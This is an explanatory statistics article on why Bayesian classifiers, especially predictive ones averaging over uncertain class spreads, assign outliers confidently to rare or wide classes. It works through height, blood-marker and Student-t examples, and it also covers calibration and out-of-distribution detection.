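# Why classifiers trained on unbalanced data can confidently assign outliers to rare classes

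## What does a classifier's confidence mean for an input unlike its training data?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as a photograph to "cat" or "dog", or a blood sample to "healthy" or "diseased". It learns to do this from training data, which consists of inputs that are already labeled. Most classifiers also report a class probability, the probability they give to a class after seeing the input. When an input resembles the training data, a high class probability is often a reasonable sign that the answer is correct. For an outlier, an input unlike the training data, the class probability can be close to 100% and still be little evidence that the answer is correct. Which class receives that high probability depends partly on how many training examples each class had.

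*Robust Classification Using Posterior Probability Threshold Computation* (Ultsch and Lötsch, 2022) calculates the probability that an eleven-year-old German child of a given height is a girl. In the paper's figures, girls average 149.81 cm with a standard deviation of 0.58 cm, and boys average 151.03 cm with a standard deviation of 0.51 cm. The paper describes each sex by a normal (bell-shaped) curve and compares the two curves at each height. This method classifies children below 150.43 cm as girls, those from there to 159.55 cm as boys, and anyone taller as a girl again, which leads to the absurd conclusion that "all giants are female". This happens because the girls' curve is wider, so at great enough heights it lies above the boys' curve, even though the boys' average is nearer.

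### Bayes' rule and the closed label set

The calculation needs two things for each class. One is the prior $\pi_c$, the probability of class $c$ before anyone looks at the input, here one half for each sex. The other is the density $p(x \mid c)$, which measures how thickly the members of class $c$ lie around the value $x$. Bayes' rule combines them into the class probability:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\pi_c \, p(x \mid c)}{\sum_k \pi_k \, p(x \mid k)}$$

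The sum underneath runs over all the known classes. Statisticians call it the evidence, and it measures how probable the input was in the first place. In a comparison of two classes it cancels, and taking logarithms leaves a plain sum:

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b} + \log \frac{p(x \mid a)}{p(x \mid b)}$$

The left side is the log-odds of class $a$ against class $b$. Zero means even odds. With natural logarithms, 6.9 means a thousand to one, or a class probability of 99.9%. For the two height curves, with $g$ for girls and $b$ for boys, the density term works out as

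$$\log \frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma_g} + \frac{(x-\mu_b)^2}{2\sigma_b^2} - \frac{(x-\mu_g)^2}{2\sigma_g^2}$$

where $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. Because $\sigma_g$ is larger than $\sigma_b$, the terms in $x^2$ leave a positive remainder, and the log-odds in favour of "girl" grow without limit as $x$ moves away in either direction. At 160 cm they are 1.9 (87% girl), at 161 cm they are 6.9 (99.9%), and at 170 cm they have reached 92.

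At 161 cm, the girls' curve has a density of about $1.5 \times 10^{-80}$ per centimetre and the boys' curve about $1.4 \times 10^{-83}$, so a child of that height is practically impossible on either curve. The probability of "girl" is still 99.9% because, with equal priors, it depends only on the ratio of the two densities, which is about a thousand to one. Densities of 0.2 and 0.0002, which would describe an entirely ordinary girl, give the same 99.9%. The evidence differs between the two cases by about 79 orders of magnitude, but this difference disappears when the densities are divided by the evidence to get class probabilities.

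The division is legitimate only if every input belongs to one of the known classes, an assumption called the closed label set. If a 161 cm child must be either a girl or a boy, it makes sense to ask only which class explains the height better, even if both explain it very poorly. If the input might instead be a lamp post, Bayes' rule over the two classes does not include that possibility. Ultsch and Lötsch call the result a systematic error in Bayesian reasoning and propose withholding the answer where the evidence is too low. "Error" is a slightly harsh word, since the arithmetic is correct for the curves and classes used.

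The curves themselves are doubtful, because the figures of 0.58 and 0.51 cm look like the uncertainty in each population's mean height, and the heights of individual children vary far more. The means come from *Height and body-mass index trajectories of school-aged children and adolescents* (Rodriguez-Martinez, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), which pooled 2,181 studies to estimate them. In *Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults* (Fryar, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the standard error of the mean height of American girls aged ten and eleven is 0.8 cm, while the middle 90% of these girls range from 133.9 to 163.4 cm. A girl of 161 cm is therefore tall but still within that range.

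With realistic spreads the mechanism is the same, but the effect is much milder. *Relationship between body mass index and physical fitness in Italian prepubertal schoolchildren* gives a standard deviation of 7 cm for eleven-year-olds of both sexes. If the spreads were exactly equal, the $x^2$ terms would cancel and there would be no upper boundary. If they are instead 7.2 cm for girls and 6.7 cm for boys, with the same German means, the upper boundary moves to about 170 cm. The classifier then gives a child of 180 cm only a 62% probability of being a girl, and the probability doesn't reach 99.9% until about 228 cm.

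### Extreme members and outliers

Ultsch and Lötsch also give a sounder example, in which the spreads were measured. The concentration of C18Cer, a fatty molecule in the blood, averaged 74.4 ng/mL (standard deviation 36.3) in 102 patients with multiple sclerosis and 86.9 ng/mL (standard deviation 29.8) in 301 healthy controls. Patients have the lower mean and the wider spread, like the girls in the height example, so the classifier labels everyone above 159 ng/mL as diseased. If C18Cer were a diagnostic marker, these people would show the least sign of the disease. At least 1% of the classifications were wrong for this reason.

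The people above 159 ng/mL are extreme members, meaning unusual inputs that still belong to a known class. An outlier, in the sense that matters most here, belongs to neither class, as with a mislabelled tube of horse serum. The field uses the term more loosely. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) counts an input as out-of-distribution if its label or its feature values fall outside the training set, which would include both the horse serum and a healthy person with a record C18Cer reading. The distinction matters because only the extreme member has a correct answer among the classifier's classes, yet the classifier gives both the same class probability at the same reading.

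Typicality comes closer than class probability to what a user would want to know about the horse. It measures how ordinary an input is for one class, without reference to the others. A simple version is the share of the class that lies at least as far from the class mean as the input does. On the fitted curves, about one patient in 1,900 and one control in 6,700 lie as far from their group's mean as a reading of 200 ng/mL. The reading is therefore atypical of both groups, yet with equal priors the class probability of "patient" is 73%. Forensic anthropologists have long used both typicality and class probability to compare an unidentified skull with reference populations, because the standard method must assign the skull to one of the groups even if it came from none of them.

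Typicality also has problems. In *Of Typicality and Predictive Distributions in Discriminant Function Analysis*, Konigsberg and Frankenberg describe its limitations for skulls and argue for computing each group's full predictive distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that typicality differs from density, since a region can have a high density but be so small that samples almost never land in it. Different definitions of typicality can also flag different inputs.

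Wide classes can also capture points that lie between other classes, not only points at the two ends of a single scale. Ultsch and Lötsch fitted three normal distributions to 296,755 blood cells, using two surface proteins as measurements. The widest class, which was for cells low in the protein CD45, also captured cells with high CD45 that lay between the other two classes. This misclassified about 6% of the data. The error is visible on a two-dimensional plot, but it can easily go unnoticed when there are too many measurements to show on one.

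### Classifiers without densities

All the classifiers so far are generative, meaning that they model the distribution of inputs in each class and then compare the densities by Bayes' rule. A generative classifier computes the evidence as part of this calculation, so a user can still retrieve it. A discriminative classifier, such as logistic regression or a neural network with the usual softmax output, models the class probabilities directly. Softmax exponentiates the score for each class and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the output unchanged, so the output again doesn't reflect the absolute level, and the classifier has no input density for a user to retrieve.

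Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how confident neural networks are on inputs unlike their training data. Their network for handwritten digits misclassified only 1.69% of test images. When they fed it random noise, it gave its top digit a mean probability of 91%, and for printed characters from another dataset the mean was 92%. These percentages couldn't be taken at face value, but they were still useful for comparing inputs, since a randomly chosen real digit received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

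Researchers disagree about how well ranking inputs by confidence can separate outliers from ordinary inputs, and Li and colleagues are pessimistic. A network that separates cats from dogs learns the features that distinguish cats from dogs. If an airplane happens to have one of those features, the network can classify it with confidence, because it was never trained to detect images that look like neither. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They set a cut-off on confidence (and on similar scores) that 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs passed. On average, more than 60% of the outlying images passed too. An ordinary photograph can also be mistaken for an outlier if it contains two of the known objects, because either label would fit and the confidence is therefore low. The class probability measures doubt about which class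 an input belongs to, which is separate from doubt about whether it belongs to any of them.

### What calibration promises

The usual test of whether to trust class probabilities is calibration, meaning how closely they match observed frequencies over a given population of inputs. A well-calibrated classifier is right on about 80% of the inputs to which it gives 80% confidence. This version checks only the class with the highest probability. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) also evaluates stricter versions, which check each class separately or all the probabilities together.

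The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $n$ test inputs into $M$ bins by confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m \bigr|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of inputs in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ the share of them that the classifier got right, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ their average confidence. Suppose 600 of 1,000 inputs have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 93%, and the other 400 have 70% and 75%. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.032$. The number is rougher than it looks. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that ECE with fixed bins can be substantially biased and depends on where one draws the bins. A classifier can also score well by giving every input the same probability, as long as that probability matches the overall frequency.

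Because of the weights $n_m/n$, ECE is an average over the test inputs. These normally come from the same source as the training data, and a kind of input that never occurs among them has no effect on ECE. In the original height example, the chance that a child drawn from either curve is taller than 159.55 cm is below one in $10^{60}$. Swapping "girl" and "boy" for every height above that line would not change the ECE on any held-out sample anyone could collect. A classifier can therefore have a good ECE on held-out data and behave in any way at all on inputs from outside that population.

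*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) observes that most researchers evaluated new calibration methods with calibration and test data from the same distribution. Studies that tested on data from a different distribution found that calibration did not carry over. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides a network's scores by a constant chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy on held-out data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted the constant on clear satellite images and then tested a network on heavily clouded ones. The expected calibration error, which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe shifts such corrections can leave a network worse calibrated than no correction.

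These experiments concern altered images that still belong to known classes, which are an easier case than outliers. For such images, giving more weight to held-out inputs that resemble the new ones can sometimes correct the estimate. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* explains that this requires labels to depend on inputs in the same way in both populations, and the held-out data to cover the region where the new inputs lie. An outlier breaks the second condition almost by definition, because there are no held-out inputs near it to reweight.

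### Rare in the labels, rare in the world

A labelled set is skewed when some classes have many more examples than others. Reuters 52, a collection of news stories that Hendrycks and Gimpel used, has slightly over 9,000 stories on 52 subjects, with as few as three on one subject. A rare class has few labelled training examples, and a common class has many. These terms describe the labelled data, not how often a class occurs in the world. A disease that is rare in the population may be well represented in a hospital's records, and a language with millions of speakers may have hardly any labelled text.

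The two kinds of rarity enter the log-odds in different places. How common a class is in the world belongs in the prior. The C18Cer data contain one patient for every three controls, but that ratio reflects whom the researchers recruited, not how common multiple sclerosis is among adults. With equal priors, the boundary is at 159 ng/mL. Priors that match the label counts move it to about 203 ng/mL, and an illustrative prior of one patient per thousand people moves it to about 313 ng/mL. With all three priors, the classifier still assigns every value above the boundary to "patient", because the prior adds a fixed amount to the log-odds and the $x^2$ term eventually exceeds it.

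The number of labeled examples in a class limits how well we can estimate its density, which depends on the class's mean and spread. A wrong prior is easy to correct once someone looks up the true frequency, but a spread estimated from three examples stays uncertain until more examples are collected.

In the C18Cer data, the patients' wider spread may have been an accident of biology or sampling, but a shortage of examples can also widen a class by itself. A Bayesian classifier that averages over the uncertainty about a class's mean and spread gives a rare class a broader curve with heavier tails (a Student-t distribution, in the standard case). Far from all the data, the class with the heaviest tail gets the highest probability, so the classifier can make its most confident predictions for the class it has the least information about.

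## How does the number of examples in a class shape its predictive distribution?

A generative classifier estimates a density for each class from the class's training examples and prior assumptions. The quickest method is to calculate the mean and standard deviation of the examples and use the normal curve with those values. A classifier that does this is called a plug-in classifier, because it plugs the estimates into the formula as if they were the true values. This does little harm for a class with 500 examples, but for a class with five, the true standard deviation could easily be one and a half times the estimate, and the plug-in curve doesn't reflect that uncertainty.

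A predictive classifier averages the normal curves for all plausible pairs of mean and variance, weighting each curve by how probable its pair is given the examples. The result is the posterior predictive distribution, the distribution of a new input from the class given those examples and a prior. In 1964 the statistician Seymour Geisser used such distributions to find the odds that an observation belongs to one of several normal populations. He solved the problem under several assumptions about what is known of the populations, and applied the method to a problem in genetics.

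### The derivation for one feature

Suppose a class has $n$ examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a single measurement, drawn independently from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Their average is $\bar{x}$, and their sample variance is $s^2 = \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2/(n-1)$. The standard non-informative prior for $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ is $p(\mu, \sigma^2) \propto 1/\sigma^2$, which gives equal weight to every value of the mean and every order of magnitude of the standard deviation.

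Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, derives what the $n$ examples then imply about the unknown mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The quantity $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which describes how far the true variance $\sigma^2$ may lie from the sample variance $s^2$. Given $\sigma^2$, the mean $\mu$ follows a normal distribution around the sample mean $\bar{x}$ with variance $\sigma^2/n$.

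A new input $x$ differs from $\bar{x}$ for two reasons: $\mu$ differs from $\bar{x}$, and $x$ differs from $\mu$. The variances add, so for a given $\sigma^2$ the new input is normal around $\bar{x}$ with variance $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$. What remains is to average over $\sigma^2$, where $D$ stands for the examples:

$$p(x \mid D) = \int \mathcal{N}\!\left(x;\ \bar{x},\ \sigma^2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\right) p(\sigma^2 \mid D)\, d\sigma^2$$

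Writing out both densities and collecting the powers of $\sigma^2$ gives

$$p(x \mid D) \propto \int (\sigma^2)^{-n/2 - 1} \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[(n-1)s^2 + \frac{n}{n+1}(x - \bar{x})^2\right]\right) d\sigma^2$$

An integral of this form is proportional to the square bracket raised to the power $-n/2$. After dividing out a constant, the result is

$$p(x \mid D) \propto \left(1 + \frac{t^2}{n-1}\right)^{-n/2}, \qquad t = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}$$

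This predictive distribution is a Student-t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, centre $\bar{x}$ and squared scale $s^2(1+1/n)$. The degrees of freedom determine how fast its tails fall. Far from the centre, the density is roughly proportional to the distance raised to the power $-n$, so doubling the distance divides the density by about $2^n$, which is 8 for three examples and 32 for five. For a normal curve, doubling the distance from 5 to 10 standard deviations divides the density by about $2 \times 10^{16}$.

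Minka (1998), in *Inferring a Gaussian distribution*, takes a shorter route to the same family of curves. The density of a new input given the examples equals the probability of the examples with the new input added, divided by their probability without it. Under the standard prior, the probability of a set of examples depends on their spread only through $S$, the sum of squared deviations from their mean, and is proportional to $S^{-(n-1)/2}$. Adding $x$ increases the sum to $S' = S + \frac{n}{n+1}(x - \bar{x})^2$, so

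$$p(x \mid D) \propto \frac{S^{(n-1)/2}}{(S')^{n/2}}$$

which is the same Student-t. The ratio also makes the role of $n$ easier to see. A distant input is improbable because it would greatly increase the sum of squares, and the exponent on that increase is half the number of examples.

### Where the heavy tail comes from

The average has heavy tails, even though every curve in it is normal and has thin tails, because a few of the curves are very wide. With five examples, the true standard deviation has a 5% chance of being below $0.65s$, an even chance of being above $1.09s$, and a 5% chance of being above $2.37s$. Allowing for the uncertainty about the mean, a member of the class would lie more than $5s$ from $\bar{x}$ about three times in 100,000 if the true standard deviation is $1.09s$, but about once in 18 if it is $2.37s$.

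The average over all plausible values is about one in 97. Standard deviations above $2s$ have a combined probability of 9%, but they contribute about 87% of that average. For points further out, they contribute even more. A predictive distribution can therefore have a heavy tail even though the model assumes the class is normal. The tail comes only from uncertainty about how wide the class is. *The Multivariate Normal Distribution*, a set of course notes, makes the same point for several features, where the average is over covariance matrices.

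With two examples, the predictive distribution is a Cauchy distribution (one degree of freedom), whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. With one example, there is no sample variance, and the standard prior gives no predictive distribution.

### Uncertainty about the mean and about the variance

When a class has few examples, both its mean and its variance are uncertain. Uncertainty about the mean widens the predictive distribution by a factor of $\sqrt{1+1/n}$, which is at most $\sqrt{2}$, but the distribution would still be normal if the variance were known. Uncertainty about the variance changes the distribution's shape from a normal to a Student-t.

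The table gives the two effects for four class sizes. The multiplier is the number of scale units from $\bar{x}$ within which 95% of the Student-t lies. For a normal curve, it is 1.960. Multiplying it by the factor for the mean gives the half-width of the 95% interval for a new input. The true standard deviation is below the value in the last column with 95% probability.

| Examples | Degrees of freedom | Factor for the mean | Multiplier | 95% half-width | Upper bound on $\sigma$ |
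|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.1547 | 4.303 | $4.97s$ | $4.42s$ |
| 5 | 4 | 1.0954 | 2.776 | $3.04s$ | $2.37s$ |
| 20 | 19 | 1.0247 | 2.093 | $2.14s$ | $1.37s$ |
| 500 | 499 | 1.0010 | 1.965 | $1.97s$ | $1.06s$ |

With three examples, uncertainty about the mean widens the interval by 15%, while uncertainty about the variance more than doubles its width. The difference is much larger in the tail. For a class with five examples, the plug-in curve gives a probability of one in 1.7 million to inputs more than $5s$ from the mean. Allowing for uncertainty about the mean raises this to about one in 200,000, and also allowing for uncertainty about the variance raises it to one in 97. With 500 examples, allowing for both gives about one in 1.2 million, close to the plug-in probability.

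At 500 examples, the predictive distribution matches the normal curve only where members of the class are likely to fall. Minka plotted a Student-t predictive against the normal curve and could no longer tell them apart above 75 examples, but this kind of plot shows the middle of the distribution. At $50s$ from the mean, the normal curve has dropped to about $10^{-543}$ of its peak, the predictive curve for 500 examples to about $10^{-195}$ of its peak, and the predictive curve for five examples to about $10^{-7}$. Far from the training data, these differences determine which class the classifier chooses.

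### The prior's share

The half-widths in the table also depend on the prior, and statisticians don't agree on a single non-informative one. Minka requires the prior to stay the same when the origin or units of measurement change, which gives a prior proportional to $\sigma^{-3}$ instead of $\sigma^{-2}$. This adds one degree of freedom and slightly reduces the scale. At 500 examples the half-width changes by only about $0.002s$, but at five it falls from $3.04s$ to $2.52s$, and at three from $4.97s$ to $3.00s$.

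One reason to keep the standard prior for a single feature is that, over repeated samples from a normal class, its 95% interval contains the next member of the class exactly 95% of the time. With three examples, the interval from Minka's prior contains it about 88% of the time. Another reason is that the standard prior is what statisticians call the right invariant prior for this problem. Kato (2008) notes in *Improved prediction for a multivariate normal distribution with unknown mean and variance* that the predictive density from such a prior is minimax under Kullback–Leibler loss, a common measure of how far one distribution is from another. This means that no other predictive density has a smaller worst-case expected loss.

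Often, though, we know something about the class beforehand, such as the usual spread of similar classes. A conjugate prior is a convenient way to include this knowledge, because the posterior has the same form as the prior and only the parameters change. Minka describes a conjugate prior as a set of virtual examples added to the real ones.

For one feature the conjugate prior is the normal-inverse-chi-squared distribution, which has four settings. The prior guess for the mean is $\mu_0$, and $\kappa_0$ is the number of virtual examples behind that guess. The prior guess for the variance is $\sigma_0^2$, and $\nu_0$ is the number of virtual examples behind it. After $n$ real examples, Murphy gives the updated settings as

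$$\kappa_n = \kappa_0 + n, \qquad \nu_n = \nu_0 + n, \qquad \mu_n = \frac{\kappa_0 \mu_0 + n\bar{x}}{\kappa_n}$$

$$\nu_n \sigma_n^2 = \nu_0 \sigma_0^2 + \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 + \frac{\kappa_0 n}{\kappa_0 + n}(\bar{x} - \mu_0)^2$$

The second line adds a sum of squares from the prior, a sum of squares from the examples, and a term that grows as the examples lie farther from the prior mean. The predictive distribution is a Student-t with $\nu_n$ degrees of freedom, centre $\mu_n$ and squared scale $\sigma_n^2(1 + 1/\kappa_n)$. The standard non-informative prior corresponds to $\kappa_0 = 0$, $\nu_0 = -1$ and $\sigma_0 = 0$, which again gives $n-1$ degrees of freedom.

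Suppose the study of the blood molecule C18Cer had included a third group of only three patients, with readings of 60, 75 and 90 ng/mL. These readings have a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 15. Under the standard prior, the predictive distribution is a Student-t with 2 degrees of freedom and a scale of 17.3, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 149.5 ng/mL.

The two larger groups suggest that a mean near 85 and a standard deviation near 30 would be normal for this molecule. Take $\mu_0 = 85$ with $\kappa_0 = 1$, and $\sigma_0 = 30$ with $\nu_0 = 4$. The update then goes as follows:

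- The counts become $\kappa_n = 4$ and $\nu_n = 7$.
- The centre becomes $(85 + 3 \times 75)/4 = 77.5$.
- The sum of squares becomes $3600 + 450 + 75 = 4125$, and dividing by 7 gives a variance of about 589.
- The squared scale becomes $589 \times 1.25$, or about 737, so the scale is 27.1.

The scale rises from 17.3 to 27.1 because the prior is set for a wider group and supplies 3,600 of the 4,125 units in the sum of squares. The 95% interval still narrows, to about 13 to 142 ng/mL, because the degrees of freedom rise from 2 to 7. The extra degrees of freedom matter much more than the larger scale in the far tail, where the probability of a reading above 300 ng/mL drops from one in 340 to about one in 26,000.

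The prior's scale, $\sigma_0$, matters more when $n$ is small. Reducing $\sigma_0$ from 30 to 10 lowers the half-width for the group of three from 64 to 30 ng/mL. If the group had 300 patients with the same mean and standard deviation, the half-width would fall only from 30.1 to 29.4 ng/mL. A classifier that uses one prior for all classes therefore gives rare classes roughly the spread that the prior describes, and common classes roughly the spread of their own examples.

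### Several features

Most classifiers use many features. A class then has a mean for each of the $d$ features and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance of each feature and how the features vary together. The normal-inverse-Wishart prior extends the one-feature prior to this case. It replaces $\nu_0\sigma_0^2$ with a matrix $\Lambda_0$, and the sum of squares with the scatter matrix $S = \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^\top$. The counts and the centre update as before, and the matrix updates by the same addition:

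$$\Lambda_n = \Lambda_0 + S + \frac{\kappa_0 n}{\kappa_0 + n}(\bar{x} - \mu_0)(\bar{x} - \mu_0)^\top$$

The predictive distribution is a multivariate Student-t with centre $\mu_n$ and

$$\nu = \nu_0 + n - d + 1, \qquad \text{scale matrix} = \frac{\kappa_n + 1}{\kappa_n\, \nu}\, \Lambda_n$$

Each example still adds one degree of freedom, but each feature after the first removes one. Under the inverse-Wishart distribution, the variance of any single feature follows the same distribution as in the one-feature case, with $d-1$ fewer degrees of freedom. The usual non-informative prior for several features, proportional to $|\Sigma|^{-(d+1)/2}$, leaves $n-d$ degrees of freedom.

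This prior can be reasonable for one feature but a strong assumption for twenty, because adding features can widen the predictive distribution of the original one even when its measurements stay the same. For a class with 25 examples and a single feature, the predictive distribution has 24 degrees of freedom and a 95% half-width of $2.1s$. If 19 other features are added and all 20 are analysed together, the original feature's distribution has 5 degrees of freedom and a half-width of $5.7s$.

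The number of features has less effect on the density far from the centre. The multivariate Student-t density is proportional to

$$\left(1 + \frac{\Delta^2}{\nu}\right)^{-(\nu + d)/2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance from the centre, measured relative to the scale matrix. Far out, the density falls in proportion to the distance raised to the power $-(\nu + d)$. Since $\nu + d = \nu_0 + n + 1$, the number of features cancels. With the non-informative prior the power is $-n$, exactly as for one feature.

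### Fewer examples than features

Three points in space always lie on a plane, so their spread at right angles to that plane is zero. In the same way, $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions vary in at most $n-1$ directions. When $n$ is no larger than $d$, the examples don't vary at all in at least one direction. A plug-in classifier then can't invert its covariance matrix, so its density is undefined. *Bayesian Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (Srivastava, Gupta and Frigyik, 2007) calls the estimation problem ill-posed.

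Averaging over the unknowns isn't enough when a class has no more examples than features. The non-informative prior then gives $n-d$ degrees of freedom, which is zero or negative, and Minka shows that the result is no longer a proper distribution. His remedy is a conjugate prior. If it is proper, $\nu_0 > d-1$, which keeps the degrees of freedom above $n$ however many features there are. Having more features than examples is common in medicine. Sheikh and Coolen (2017), in *Accurate Bayesian Data Classification without Hyperparameter Cross-validation*, mention rare diseases, for which a study may have few patients but many measurements on each, such as gene activity. They also observe that the prior matters more as the number of features grows.

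The choice of $\nu_0$ can matter a lot when a class has few examples. With 5 examples and 100 features, setting $\nu_0 = 102$ gives the predictive distribution $102 + 5 - 99 = 8$ degrees of freedom and a heavy tail. Setting $\nu_0 = 1000$ gives it 906, which makes it close to normal for all but very distant inputs. The examples contribute five degrees of freedom in both cases, so $\nu_0$ determines whether the tail is heavy or light. With 5,000 examples, the same two priors give 5,003 and 5,901 degrees of freedom.

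The prior also sets the width in directions where the examples don't vary. Suppose we scale $\Lambda_0$ so that the prior's average covariance is the same for both values of $\nu_0$, and consider a direction in which the five examples show no variation and agree with the prior mean. After the update, the expected variance in that direction is about 99% of its prior value with $\nu_0 = 1000$, but a sixth of it with $\nu_0 = 102$. The weaker prior gives more weight to the lack of variation among the examples, even though five examples in 100 dimensions are bound to show none in most directions. The class's predictive distribution then has heavy tails but may be much too narrow near its center.

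We can learn $\nu_0$ from all the classes together instead of choosing it by hand. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, do this for image embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained network produces from images. They set the prior's average covariance to the average covariance within the classes, and choose the $\nu_0$ that makes the training data most probable. If the classes have similar covariance matrices, the fitted $\nu_0$ will be large, which will give even a rare class a light tail. They found that full covariance matrices can overfit even with this prior when there are many features, so they also tried diagonal matrices, which ignore how features vary together. With a separate conjugate prior on each variance, the one-feature update applies to every feature, and extra features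 no longer reduce the degrees of freedom.

As $\nu_0$ grows without limit, all classes come to have the same covariance matrix, an assumption called shared covariance. The Student-t then becomes a normal distribution, and having few examples affects a class's predictive distribution only through uncertainty about the mean. Linderman and colleagues found evidence against shared covariance in ImageNet, where the covariance matrices of the 1,000 classes differed more than they would from chance variation between samples.

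## Why does the rare class win far from the training data?

When each class has its own mean and variance, its predictive density far from the training data falls as a power of distance. With the standard prior, that power is −n, where n is the number of training examples in the class. If the rare class has 5 examples and the common class has 500, the rare class's density falls much more slowly and eventually exceeds the common class's, however low it starts. A predictive classifier therefore assigns any input that is far enough away to the rare class, even if the common class lies between the input and the rare class.

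### The tail-ratio rule

With one feature and the standard prior, the logarithm of a class's predictive density at a point $x$ far from its $n$ examples is approximately $B - n\log|x|$, where $B$ does not depend on $x$. The error in this approximation shrinks to zero as $|x|$ grows.

Now compare a rare class $r$ with a common class $c$. Subtracting one log density from the other and adding the class priors gives

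$$\log \frac{P(r \mid x)}{P(c \mid x)} \approx (n_c - n_r)\log|x| + \log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_c} + B_r - B_c$$

Only the first term changes with $x$, and it depends only on the size of $x$. Because $n_c$ is larger than $n_r$, this term grows without limit as $x$ moves away from zero in either direction, so the probability of the rare class tends to one.

The class priors only add a constant, as they did in the C18Cer example. Many classifiers take these priors from the label counts. Linderman and colleagues multiply each class's predictive density by its number of examples, as do Gu, Teng and He (2026) in *DP-BOA*, a classifier that can add new classes as it runs. *An uncertainty-aware Bayesian framework for machine learning classification models* (Bilson, McCrory and Pustogvar, 2025) multiplies by the number of examples plus one. With 500 examples of the common class and five of the rare one,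 the first weighting favours the common class by 100 to 1 and the second by 83.5 to 1, at every distance.

The rule also holds for other priors on the mean and variance, if all classes share the same one. A conjugate prior with strength $\nu_0$ changes the power from $n$ to $\nu_0 + n + 1$, and the $\nu_0 + 1$ cancels when classes are compared. The prior that Minka prefers gives a power of $n+1$, which also leaves the difference between classes unchanged. If the classes have priors of different strengths, the class with the smallest total of real and virtual examples wins. With five real examples of the rare class and 500 of the common class, a designer could therefore make the common class win by giving the rare class at least 496 more virtual examples than the common class.

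With several features, the powers stay the same, so the factor is $n_c - n_r$ in every direction and only the constant differs. The rare class therefore wins everywhere outside a bounded region around the data.

A classifier that treats the features as independent can favor the rare class much more strongly. It multiplies one Student-t density per feature, so the log-odds term for an input far out on all $d$ features is $d(n_c - n_r)\log|x|$. With 20 features, the factor on $\log|x|$ is 20 times as large as with a full covariance matrix. If only one feature is far out, the factor is $n_c - n_r$, as before.

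Two classes of equal size have tails that fall at the same rate, so the ratio of their densities approaches a finite limit. Under the standard prior for one feature, this limit is the ratio of their standard deviations to the power $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of examples in each class. For two classes of 20 examples with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1, it is $1.2^{19}$, or about 32 to 1 in favour of the wider class.

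### Five hundred examples against five

Suppose the common class has 500 examples with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the rare class has five examples with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the class priors favour the common class by 100 to 1. The predictive distribution for the common class is a Student-t with 499 degrees of freedom and a squared scale of 1.002. For the rare class, it is a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom and a squared scale of 1.2. The table shows what happens as an input moves left from the centre of the common class, away from the rare class.

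| Input | Density, rare class | Density, common class | Ratio | Probability of rare class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.024 | 0.40 | 0.061 | 0.06% |
| −3 | 0.0016 | 0.0046 | 0.35 | 0.35% |
| −4 | $8.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 5.4 | 5.1% |
| −5 | $4.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 219 | 69% |
| −6 | $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 22,500 | 99.6% |
| −10 | $4.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6.4 \times 10^{-21}$ | $6.8 \times 10^{15}$ | over 99.9999% |

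The common class wins between about −4.8 and 3.1, and the rare class wins everywhere else. At the rare class's own mean of 3, its probability is only 43%, because the 100-to-1 prior in favor of the common class outweighs the density ratio of 74 in favor of the rare class. The classifier is far more confident in the rare class at −6, nine standard deviations from that class's mean, than at the mean.

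A plug-in classifier with the same means and both standard deviations set to 1 has log-odds of $3x - 4.5 - \log 100$ in favour of the rare class. This is a straight line, with a single boundary at about 3.04. At −10, the plug-in classifier favours the common class by about $10^{17}$ to 1, while the predictive classifier favours the rare class by about $7 \times 10^{13}$ to 1. The two classifiers have the same training data, means, estimated standard deviations and class priors, and differ only in whether they average over the uncertainty.

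This disagreement arises because the rare class's spread is much less certain than the common class's. Five examples with a standard deviation of 1 leave about a 0.3% chance that the true standard deviation is above 5. If it is 5, an input at −10 is only 2.6 standard deviations from the rare class's mean. For the common class, the chance of a true standard deviation above 5 is about $10^{-246}$. An input at −10 is therefore very improbable under either class, but much more so under the common class.

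Changing the class priors moves the left boundary relatively little, from −3.4 with equal priors to −6.7 with priors of a million to one against the rare class. Adding examples of the rare class moves it more. With the priors fixed at 100 to 1, the boundary moves from −6.8 with 20 rare examples to −12.1 with 100.

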